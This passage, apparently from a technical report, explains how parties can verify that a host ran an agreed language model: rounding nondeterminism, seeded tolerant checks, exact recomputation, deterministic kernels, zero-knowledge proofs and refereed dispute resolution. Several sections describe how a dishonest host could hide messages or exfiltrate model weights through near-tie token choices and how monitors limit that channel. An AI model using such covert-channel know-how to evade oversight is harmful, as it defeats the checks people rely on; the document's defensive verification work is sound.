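The parties would also have to wait until after the check to learn the answer. If H announced before the check that B owed four million dollars, A and B would both know the claim, and a corrupt employee could load it into an executor, which isn't supposed to have it. It would be safer for H to commit to the figure without revealing it, and for A and B to seal their clusters before H sends in the record. The room would release the figure only after the clusters had reproduced it.

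A majority vote among the three clusters wouldn't protect either company. If H colluded with A, their clusters could outvote B's and approve a false figure. Requiring all three clusters to agree would prevent this, because no figure could be released without the approval of B's cluster. But it would also give each party a veto. B could program its cluster to fail whenever the damages exceeded three million dollars, which would block the result and let B learn that it was above that amount. A and B would therefore need to agree, before the first check, on how to handle conflicting results.

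*EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own commercial system, describes another approach for several parties that rely on a separate host. The host publishes its results in encrypted form, and any verifier may rerun the computation during a challenge period. If the results differ, the host loses money it has deposited. To keep the prompts secret, the system divides control of the decryption key among several holders and requires machines to pass attestation before they can decrypt anything. A and B could therefore check H separately, without building a shared room or getting each other's approval. But they would have to trust the chip maker and trust that not enough key holders would collude to release the prompts. Two companies might accept those conditions for a four-million-dollar dispute, and the deposit could be large enough to deter H from lying about it.

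## Making honest recomputations give the same answer

If H's answer and a recomputation differ, the auditing environment withholds the result, and a deposit scheme fines the host. But the same model, run honestly on the same input, can produce different text on two computers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely next word fragment rather than picking one at random.

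### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store the numbers in an AI model to limited precision and round after each addition, so a machine that is working correctly can get different sums from the same numbers if it adds them in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

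A large language model needs billions of additions for each word fragment. A GPU splits every long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The chip's circuits determine the smallest pieces. Nvidia's A100, for example, adds eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations group them differently. Software controls how the GPU combines the pieces, and a new version may combine them differently. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

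The third influence is batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The fastest way to split a sum for four requests may be slow for 40, so the software switches methods as traffic changes. B's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers H was serving at that moment.

Most rounding differences are too small to change the text, but occasionally two candidates for the next fragment are nearly tied and rounding decides between them. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found such a case 280 fragments into an answer, where one candidate's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and another candidate overtook it. The model then continued from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of fragments, but they had almost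 nothing in common after the first difference.

### A false alarm and an excuse

If A and B required identical text, H could fail a check merely because its servers were busy. But if they accepted any mismatch that H blamed on rounding, H could use that excuse to cover running a cheaper model, hiding a message in its choice of words, or processing undeclared requests alongside declared ones.

Accidental faults make the excuse more believable. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of its use of software tools. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

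The verifiers can either allow for small differences and measure them, or reproduce H's rounding exactly.

### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues developed their method for one provider and one verifier, who must both use the same random seed. The model scores every word or part of a word that could come next, and the seed determines a random number to add to each score. The candidate with the highest total comes next in the output. A verifier with the same seed adds the same random numbers, so only a difference in the model's scores can change which one has the highest total.

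When the provider's fragment isn't the verifier's winner, the method measures how far behind it was:

*δ* = (*s*_v + *T* × *g*_v) − (*s*_c + *T* × *g*_c)

Here *s* is the model's score, *g* is the random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness counts. *v* marks the verifier's winner and *c* marks the fragment the provider claimed. Suppose B's verifier calculates totals of 8.31 for "four", 8.30 for "three" and 5.20 for "nine". The gap is 0.01 if H's answer has "three", which rounding could explain, and 3.11 if it has "nine", which is almost certainly too large for rounding to explain. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many fragments and compares the average with what honest machines produce.

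The researchers tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million fragments for each of nine set-ups. More than 98 per cent of fragments matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The researchers then introduced faults, such as storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run. The method separated these runs from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 fragments. A subtler saving, storing the model's cached results for earlier text in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 fragments to detect on the two smaller models.

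A and B need this many fragments because a slightly altered model still chooses the same fragment as the original more than 95 per cent of the time. This matters for the damages estimate because it is a single answer. If H supplies 1,000 fragments of reasoning with the figure, A and B would probably detect 4-bit weights but might miss the subtler change. They would have almost no evidence if H supplied only the figure.

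Differences in hardware also weaken the test. When the researchers counted both A100 and H200 chips as honest, the averaged gap no longer reliably detected sampling at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the 30-billion-parameter model. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored detection. One honest software package differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit saving did, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. A and B would have to agree beforehand on which chips and software count as honest, because each addition widens the range of errors they must accept.

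A simpler test, which needs no shared seed, measures only how likely the text is under the agreed model. A cheating host can defeat it by running a coarser model and adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood looks right. In the researchers' experiment, the simpler test then did little better than guessing, while the seeded test still worked.

H could also supply fingerprints, short summaries of the model's activations at each fragment. The researchers detected 4-bit weights from the fingerprints of two fragments. But fingerprints don't show how H chose the words, because H could write any answer, run the agreed model over it and produce valid fingerprints. A and B would therefore need the seeded test as well.

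### What a host can hide in near-ties

Any allowance for rounding gives a dishonest host some choice over its outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much. In its scenario, an attacker has taken over a developer's servers and smuggles out the weights by encoding them in ordinary answers. A separate verification server checks each fragment of an answer using the shared seed, so the attacker can use only fragments that rounding could plausibly have produced.

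They tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks cut the attacker's information capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would have been without them. If a server sends out about as much data each day as the model contains, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, but its list of results gives 0.01 per cent. If the rate applies to each fragment, checking 3 million fragments a day would produce up to 30,000 false alarms at the first rate and 300 at the second.

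Cankaya and colleagues converted the leftover capacity into bits. The model chooses among 151,936 possible fragments, so an unrestricted choice could carry about 17 bits. Half a per cent of 17 is 0.085, which they round up to 0.1 bits per fragment. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 fragments a second, that gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in under three days. The calculation assumes that every GPU is answering customers at full speed and that the attacker controls all the answers. It also applies one model's result to an entire site. Even so, this leak is far larger than the others that remain despite the network tap's protections, such as leaks through faked equipment failures.

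H's service for A and B is much smaller. A million answers a day, each 1,000 fragments long, would carry about 100 million hidden bits, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 years. But a damages figure of 24 bits would fit into about 240 fragments, so H could secretly analyse B's records and send A the result inside one ordinary answer.

The same freedom could change the estimate itself. If up to 2 per cent of fragments can honestly differ, an answer of 1,000 fragments has perhaps 20 places where H could choose a different fragment. H could try several, see which arguments and figures follow, and commit to the version that A had paid for. Every departure would be a near-tie, so the tolerant test could pass it. Fixing the seed after H has committed to the inputs stops H from trying different seeds to get the answer it wants, but H could still choose between near-ties.

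Cankaya and colleagues suggest letting the active warden, which already rewrites packet headers, pick each fragment. H's machines would send the warden about 50 candidates with their scores, and the warden would add just enough noise to outweigh the rounding differences, so H could no longer choose between near-ties. They estimate a delay of microseconds per fragment, but claim only that this should be possible in principle.

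### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Exact recomputation would remove both the excuse and the leftover capacity. Cankaya tested whether it is possible with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running models, on rented Nvidia GPUs. The programs ran unmodified, without the special settings that enforce repeatability but reduce speed. Repeated runs gave identical bits when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format for the weights, division of the model among chips, and batch size.

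Two different cards of the same type gave identical results, even when rented from different companies. The content of the other requests in the batch also didn't affect a request's result, as long as their number stayed the same. This would help privacy, because A's and B's verifiers could fill the rest of the batch with dummy text instead of bringing other customers' requests into the auditing environment. It may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each fragment through only some of their parts. Karvonen and colleagues note that in these models, other requests can affect which parts a fragment uses.

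H would have to record one extra number at each step, the batch size, but A and B could then compare hashes. Hashes don't work for a test that tolerates small differences, because any difference changes the hash. When every bit should match, one hash of the activations at the end of a long answer can represent the whole computation that led to them, and H doesn't have to store the activations.

Cankaya's emulator, which imitates Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, adds numbers in the same order as each chip and looks up the chip's approximations in tables, including a 4-gigabyte table for a single function. In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, the emulator's results for one of the two main components of each layer exactly matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the other component, attention, which relates each token to the earlier text, the results matched in all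 71 million values checked, using a 4,000-token text. Cankaya also validated a complete pass through the model's 36 layers.

The emulator has not yet reproduced a mixture-of-experts model, the type most leading models use. Cankaya found no arithmetic in one such model that the emulator lacked, and several such models gave identical results when run repeatedly on GPUs. The tests didn't cover model training or chips from makers other than Nvidia. The emulator also doesn't yet cover the closed-source routines that the standard software sometimes uses on newer Nvidia chips for texts shorter than 250 tokens.

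Emulation may be practical because verifiers recompute only a sample. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day would take about 30 server processors. This assumes that each request has 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer, that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and that imitating a GPU multiplies the work by ten. The estimate comes from counting arithmetic operations, not from timing the emulator at that scale.

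### Identical settings, different results

Repeated runs of the same model on the same input can still give different results. Lim and Yong set up a model ten times on a GPU and ran the same input three times in each set-up. They compared the second and third runs with the first, and 16 of the 20 comparisons matched. Their prototype does most of its arithmetic in whole numbers, where the order of addition doesn't matter, so they attribute the four mismatches to the steps that still use rounded numbers. They haven't identified the routine responsible.

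Cankaya found that such variation can arise when parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, since that order can change from run to run. One routine for unpacking compressed weights did this, and switching to another routine for the same model removed the problem. Lim and Yong's mismatches may have a similar cause, but their software differs from the programs Cankaya tested, so neither experiment refutes the other.

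Qi and colleagues ran the same prompt repeatedly in standard software on an H100, one request at a time, and got two or three different texts. The differences disappeared when they switched off the default attention routine, the part of the software that relates each fragment to earlier ones. Since recording the settings is not enough, H and both verifiers should run the chosen set-up many times before the service starts and exclude any routine whose results vary.

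### Making the host's answers repeatable

H could also use batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that add numbers in one fixed order so that the result is the same whatever the batch size. The fixed order rules out some of the fastest ways to divide the work.

Reports of how much batch-invariant kernels slow computation vary widely. Gond and colleagues timed a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, and found a batch-invariant kernel 63 per cent slower than Nvidia's standard one. When they timed a whole system with 11 simultaneous requests, it produced 415 tokens a second instead of 931, a loss of about 55 per cent. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 per cent for kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, and a claim by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the overhead in its V4 model is minimal.

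These figures measure different things. The 63 per cent is for one operation, while customers experience the speed of the whole system. The workload also matters, because splitting a sum helps most when a GPU has few requests. The kernel in Gond and colleagues' test couldn't split sums or use some features of newer chips. DeepSeek reported the low figure itself, using kernels it wrote for its own model. A host that runs a licensed model with general-purpose kernels should expect a larger loss unless it pays for similar engineering.

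Three newer systems try to reduce the cost.

| System | How it makes answers repeatable | Reported speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Generates text at full speed, replays it in blocks of fixed size, and redoes whatever doesn't match | Near normal when few answers need it | The cost grows with the share of answers that must be repeatable |
| BlockLock | Keeps the batch size and each request's position fixed | 0.5–0.8% slower than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a common AI toolkit | Results may change if the batch size changes |
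| Vosti | Uses fixed kernels and a formal proof that server conditions don't affect the result | 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes at generating text | Slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program |

LLM-42 saves the most when a host knows which answers must be repeatable. It would suit the damages estimate, which A and B identify in advance. It would save less on H's million routine answers, because the verifiers could challenge any of them.

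BlockLock is attractive because it adds little overhead and works with standard kernels. Its tests used models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on one or two GPUs, so they don't establish the overhead for a large model spread over many chips. The baseline was also PyTorch, not the fastest serving software.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Vosti* why a formal proof may be worth some loss of speed. They tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang while changing the batch size, the way the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups always matched. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Its proof still relies on the program that translates the kernels for the GPU, and it shows only that results are consistent, so a server could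 still give the same wrong answer every time.

Removing the effect of batch size also removes possible evidence of undeclared requests. With ordinary kernels, an undeclared request changes the batch size, which may alter the rounding in the results of the declared requests. Cankaya therefore suggests an agreement could require kernels that are sensitive to batch size. This evidence is unreliable, because batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and differences disappeared when the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

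### Checking finished text in one pass

A verifier can check an answer in less GPU time than H took to write it. To generate text, a model must finish each fragment before starting the next, and the GPU has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. A verifier already has the complete text, so it can feed in the prompt and answer together and calculate the scores at every position in one parallel pass. The model still uses only earlier text to predict each fragment, so the verifier sees what the model would have chosen at each point.

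Karvonen and colleagues put the speed advantage at 3 to 5 times, Rinberg and colleagues at 3 to 10, and Gond and colleagues at typically 10 to 100. The advantage depends on how efficiently the host generates text, because a busy server can use each fetch of the weights for many customers at once. If H's verifiers need 25 minutes of GPU time a day to regenerate 3 million fragments, a speedup of 3 to 5 times would reduce this to between 5 and 8 minutes.

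Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) claim in *VeriLLM* that checking takes only about 1 per cent of the computing resources needed for generation. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and answer, which doesn't measure the resources a parallel pass uses. The formula would give 90 per cent for the average request in Cankaya's estimate, which has a prompt of 5,400 fragments and an answer of 600. The range of 3 to 10 times is a safer basis for planning.

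B's instructor normally withholds H's claimed answer from its executor, but the executor needs that text as an input for the parallel pass. The instructor could instead withhold H's record of the activations and check whether the executor reproduces it.

One-pass checking works well with the tolerant method but is harder to combine with exact comparison. A GPU usually adds numbers in a different order when it processes finished text than when it generates text, so even an honest answer may not match bit for bit. In Qin and colleagues' tests with Llama, one of SGLang's repeatable set-ups produced the same bits both ways in only 3 of 384 comparisons, while Vosti did so in all 384. Without a system like Vosti, an exact check would have to repeat H's work step by step, losing most of the computation that one-pass checking saves.

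### Two verifiers with different machines

The differences in hardware that protect A and B against sabotage also affect rounding. For an exact check, both verifiers should reproduce the arithmetic of H's chips. A might use the same type of GPU as H, while B runs an emulator of it. Both would need the same record of the software, layout and batch sizes, and they should first compare their results on public test data. Cankaya's emulator makes this plausible for small models on some Nvidia chips, though nobody has reported such a test with two opposing verifiers.

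For a tolerant check, A and B would have to agree on the reference model, the seed, the formula and the largest acceptable gap. Wang and colleagues set their limits from tests on real hardware, so that different GPUs can check the same answer. Their system assumes that most of its many verifiers are honest, which doesn't help two opponents. A and B would have to run honest examples on both sets of machines and choose a limit that suits both. Otherwise, with a limit of 10, an honest answer might pass on A's machines with a score of 9.8 and fail on B's with 10.2.

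A second verifier also adds chances for error. If each wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest answers and either can fail H, up to 2 per cent will fail. Stricter limits catch more cheating but raise that figure. For the damages estimate, A and B have good reason to pay for exact recomputation by both verifiers, because a tolerant test could pass an answer that H had steered through near-ties. The tolerant test suits the routine answers better, because a host that saves money by using a cheaper model for them leaves evidence across thousands of fragments.

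## Zero-knowledge proofs that each side can check alone

To recompute H's answers, A and B each need a machine that can read the developer's weights and both companies' records. Zero-knowledge proofs would make those machines unnecessary. H would do all the work on its own computers and produce a file that A and B could each check without seeing the secrets or trusting a chip maker.

### What a proof covers

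For the damages estimate, H would have to prove that there are weights matching the developer's published commitment and records matching A's and B's commitments, and that running the agreed model with those weights on those records gives four million dollars. The proof could hide both the weights and the records.

Existing systems usually hide only the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, lets anyone who has the model's commitment, the question and the answer check the proof. To keep A's records from B, H would also have to prove that the hidden records match the hashes A published. H would still see the records, because it has to process them.

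The model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, normally stays public because it determines which equations H has to prove. Publishing it reveals little if the licensed model has a well-known design, but some developers would consider their architecture a trade secret. Infobae lists this disclosure among FlashProve's limits, and also reports Anthropic's warning that the time needed to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

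### How H proves a sum

H first writes the entire computation as equations over whole numbers. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets B verify such a sum without adding it up.

Suppose H has committed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and must prove their total. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. An honest H claims a total of 10 and sends B the line 3 + 4*x*, which is *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1). B adds the line's values at 0 and 1 and gets 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed. B then picks a random *x*, say 7, where the line gives 31. H then only has to prove that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 31. After a second round with a random *y*, B needs only one value of *f*, which H proves from its commitment.

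If H claims a total of 19 instead, it needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 19, such as 8 + 3*x*. This line meets the true one only at *x* = 5. If B picks 7, the false line gives 29 instead of 31, so H has to lie again in the next round, and the final value will almost certainly expose it. Real systems pick from so many numbers that H has practically no chance of a match. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates an error probability of 2^−103 for a recent system, taking into account some extra work that each attempt requires.

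Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For steps that are hard to write as sums, H proves that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

### Why a proof made for A may not convince B

The example works because H doesn't know *x* in advance. If A were doing the checking and had secretly told H that it would pick 5, H could claim 19, send the line 8 + 3*x* and pass every test. B could read the full record of the exchange and find nothing wrong. Even if A had been honest, B couldn't tell, so an interactive proof convinces only the party that picked the random numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes an interactive system in which the auditor has to stay online throughout and has no proof to pass on afterwards.

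The usual solution is for H to hash its commitment, its claim and the line, and use the result as *x*. If H changes the line, *x* changes too. A and B can repeat the hashing, so H can put the whole proof into one file without exchanging messages with them. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, is a non-interactive system of this kind for language models.

A and B can then check the same proof file separately. FlashProve comes with two verifiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). One is a fast C++ program, and the other is a slow reference version in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They agreed on every test proof. A could use one and B the other, or each could write its own from the published specification. If A falsely claimed that a proof had failed, any outsider could check the file.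 Unlike most of the designs so far, this one needs no new security argument for a second relying party, because the proof's security doesn't depend on who checks it.

A and B must agree beforehand on the commitment to the weights, which should come from the developer because H could commit to a different model. Some proof systems also need public parameters made from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated such parameters themselves for their tests and warn that this isn't secure for real use. A and B would both have to take part in generating the parameters, or choose a system that builds its commitments from hashes, as Sable and FlashProve do.

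### One proof from registration to check

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong tried to reduce the computation that proofs require by proving only part of each run. Their largest test used Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a server with 2 terabytes of memory.

1. At registration, the host converts the weights to whole numbers and commits to them. This took 5.4 hours, but the host does it only once for each version of the model.
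2. The host runs the model and keeps the intermediate values, which took 13.5 hours.
3. The host divides the run into 163 chunks and seals it by committing to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. Neighbouring chunks share a commitment, so the host can't report one value as the output of a chunk and another as the input to the next.
4. A random challenge selects three chunks. The first and last are always included because they connect the run to the question and the answer.
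5. The host proves the arithmetic inside these five chunks. Sealing and proving took 21 minutes and produced a proof of 4.34 mebibytes.
6. The verifier works out for itself which chunks the proof should contain, then checks them. This took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights.

Steps 2 to 6 took 13.9 hours, but running the model with unoptimised software on a single processor thread took up 97 per cent of that time. The text could be at most eight word fragments (tokens) long, and Lim and Yong ran the test only once. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a model of this size, but it doesn't show how fast a finished service would be. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, so they may reveal something about the model's weights.

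The chance of catching one altered chunk is 1.9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if all five chunks were chosen at random, because two of them are fixed. H could change the answer by altering just one chunk, falsifying the values halfway through and computing the rest honestly. As with the choice of answers, the random number that selects the chunks has to come from outside H, for example from A and B's joint coin flip.

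A and B can ask H to prove more chunks from the same sealed values. Proving 20 random chunks raises the chance to 12.4 per cent. For the damages estimate, they would want all 163 proved, which Lim and Yong didn't attempt. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving all 47 chunks took 21 minutes, compared with under 5 minutes for seven.

Lim and Yong also combined 12 requests into one proof, which took 3 minutes instead of an estimated 20. But all 12 requests share one random choice of chunks, so A and B can't count them as 12 separate chances to catch H.

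### Are proofs too slow?

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* calls full proofs infeasible for large models, because generating one typically takes at least 1,000 times as long as the computation itself. Some researchers put the factor at a million, after testing proofs of a chip's exact rounding on very small models.

Supporters reply that H needs to prove only a random sample of its answers. They base their estimates on zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If every proof is valid, A and B can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers are false. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 200,000.

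Once the text is complete, one pass of the model can check every token in it, just as in recomputation, so H doesn't have to prove each step separately. If it did, an answer of 600 tokens would need 600 proofs, each also covering the whole prompt, because the model takes all the earlier text into account for every new token. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the 803 seconds cover a single pass over 2,048 tokens.

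Longer texts take longer to prove. Cankaya's estimate for recomputation assumed an average request of 6,000 tokens, including the prompt. At the same speed per token, a zkLLM proof for a request of that length would take 39 minutes, and 100 GPUs could rule out only a false share above about 0.08 per cent. The true time would be longer because the work of relating tokens to each other grows with the square of the text's length. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5 per cent of the fleet, to produce the original 10,800 proofs.

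Newer systems are much faster. Solberg's Sable proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. The start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says Attestable labels its results as alpha, and Infobae notes that the company has not published its code.

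| System | Parameters | Text length | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in this test; up to 16,384 | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion per token | Up to 1,024 tokens | 110 | Yes |
| Attestable | 31 billion | Up to about 16,000 tokens | 53 | The company says so |

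The GPUs differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own software. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard program. These factors are far below a million, which makes it practical to prove a sample of answers. With FlashProve, one GPU could prove 3,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each in about 8 hours. A and B would each download about 56 gigabytes of proofs and need about 21 seconds on a single processor thread to check each proof.

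### What the fast systems still lack

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for the contract records. By default, each proof covers only one token of the answer, the one the model ranks highest given the text so far. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply didn't measurably change the speed. However, Solberg points out that checking every token uses a looser test, that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply cut short still passes.

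Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the text stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the secret weights. At 3,000 proofs a day, H would reach that number within a week. FlashProve hides the weights for about 16 million requests, or about 15 years at H's rate, before the host has to make a new commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes fresh random masking for every proof, which would remove the limit.

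Masking could create a different problem between opponents, because H generates the random numbers that hide the secrets and could choose them to carry a message. A 19-megabyte proof has plenty of room for the result of a secret analysis of B's records, and B couldn't distinguish that message from honestly generated random numbers.

The fast systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers instead of the usual rounded arithmetic. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number and original models had the same first choice at 86.3 per cent of positions. Converting two other models to whole numbers lowered their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics by less than 2 percentage points.

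H therefore can't serve the ordinary model and prove the selected answers afterwards, because honest answers would often fail. H would have to use the whole-number version for every answer that A and B might select. FlashProve's looser test accepts some differences, but it lets H influence an answer by choosing between near-ties.

### Equations that accept a false result

Using separate software doesn't protect A and B from a mistake in H's equations, because both programs check the same equations. A common mistake is to leave out a condition, so that a false result also satisfies the equations.

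Proof systems count like a clock, returning to zero at a fixed number. If that number is 101, then 60 + 60 gives 19. Unless the equations also require every result to be less than 101, H could replace 120 with 19 and both companies would accept the proof. Sable's number is about 2.1 billion, and some sums in a large model reach half that. Solberg therefore sets limits on every step and proves that each step allows only one output.

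The same problem can affect the published tables. If H used a false entry exactly 2.1 billion times, the count would return to zero and the entry would appear unused. Sable's longest proof needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into groups too small for this to happen.

Some equations deliberately allow a margin of error. Lim and Yong accept a range of results for one operation that rescales the model's internal values, and they haven't shown that every result in the range leads to the same words. Zamir, whom they cite, built networks in which small permitted errors in each layer can steer the final output. A host might therefore be able to change an answer even if it had to prove every chunk.

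FlashProve uses Lean to prove that its protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee. A mistake in it wouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights. Before relying on the system, A and B should each have their own experts read the equations and try to prove false answers on an open model.

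### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the host's work from minutes to milliseconds by checking a few random paths through the model. The host first commits to every activation. The client picks one output value, recomputes it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated values worked less well in the experiments, because a substituted model usually differed from the real one only in the later layers.

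In the paper's tests, the method never missed a substitution when the two models behaved very differently. Several ways of forging the activations also failed, but this doesn't prove that every forgery would. The formal guarantee covers only a host that uses a substantially different model, so it wouldn't protect B if A bribed H to alter one figure in an otherwise honest run. Each check also reveals activations and weights, which the developer wouldn't accept if A and B made thousands of checks.

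*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a host run a model on data it can't read. In one method, several computers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they do the calculation together. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and sets the model to process them separately from the real text. The user already knows the scores the agreed model gives these tokens and compares them with the scores that come back.

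In tests on small models, scores from honest runs differed by at most about 11 on the researchers' scale, while a single further training step produced a difference of at least 471. A related protocol was about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge method on a model with 7 billion parameters, but that comparison predates Sable and FlashProve.

A host can cheat by processing only part of the prompt. If it leaves out one token of a 100-token prompt, it has a 97 per cent chance of keeping all three test tokens and passing. If it leaves out half, it still passes about one time in eight. This is a serious weakness in the contract dispute, because B fears that H will ignore half of its records.

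The method also assumes that the weights are public and that someone trustworthy prepared the list of correct scores. It convinces only the user who hid the test tokens. If A hid them, A could tell H where they were, so B would need a separate test. Both of these methods need less computation than a full proof, but they lose its main advantage, which is that neither A nor B has to rely on the other's secrets or random choices.

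### Proofs of training

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder, because training repeats a large computation many times and changes the weights at each step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning took two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as running the step.

*zkLLMPoT* avoids this overhead by proving only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on text the auditor chose. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the proof took 53 seconds to generate and less than half a second to check. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted, but the proof can't show which data the developer used or whether the developer followed the declared procedure.

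*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to verify a training run. The developer would commit to a training plan in advance and to intermediate results during the run, while monitors recorded the traffic between machines. Proofs would then show that the starting point and the later steps followed the plan, without revealing the model's architecture. The developer could also prove throughout the run that it was keeping to agreed rules.

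Peigné and colleagues estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months to develop and would slow training by less than 10 per cent. They want to prove the chips' actual rounded arithmetic, which would remove the need for a whole-number version of the model. But the estimate of a millionfold slowdown came from tests that proved exact rounding on tiny models, so the low overhead still needs to be demonstrated. The proposal lists 13 open research and engineering problems.

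## What happens when the two verifiers disagree

Recomputation, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, leaves no file that anyone can check to settle a dispute between A and B. If A's verifier recomputes one of H's answers and passes it, while B's verifier recomputes the same answer and fails it, an outsider sees only two conflicting verdicts.

If A reports that H's answer passed verification and B reports that it failed, H may have cheated. In that case, A's verifier is faulty or compromised, or A is lying to protect H. If H's answer is correct, then B's verifier is faulty or compromised, or B is lying to incriminate H.

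If B claims that a record doesn't match H's commitment, anyone allowed to see the record can hash it again to settle the dispute. Disputes are hard to settle when both verifiers started from the same record, weights and settings but got different answers.

### Searching for the disputed step

A referee can settle the disagreement with much less computing power than rerunning the whole computation would take. This matters because a rerun would need a large machine that both companies trusted, and they couldn't agree on a shared verifier. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed that a client with little computing power can act as the referee. The client gives the same job to several servers and can identify the correct answer as long as one server is honest. The three researchers' later journal article, *Refereed delegation of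 computation*, gives such protocols that name.

If two computations start the same way and end differently, some step must have had the same inputs in both but different outputs. The referee only has to find that step and recompute it. Applying this method to the contract dispute would extend its original setting, with A's and B's verifiers taking the place of the two servers.

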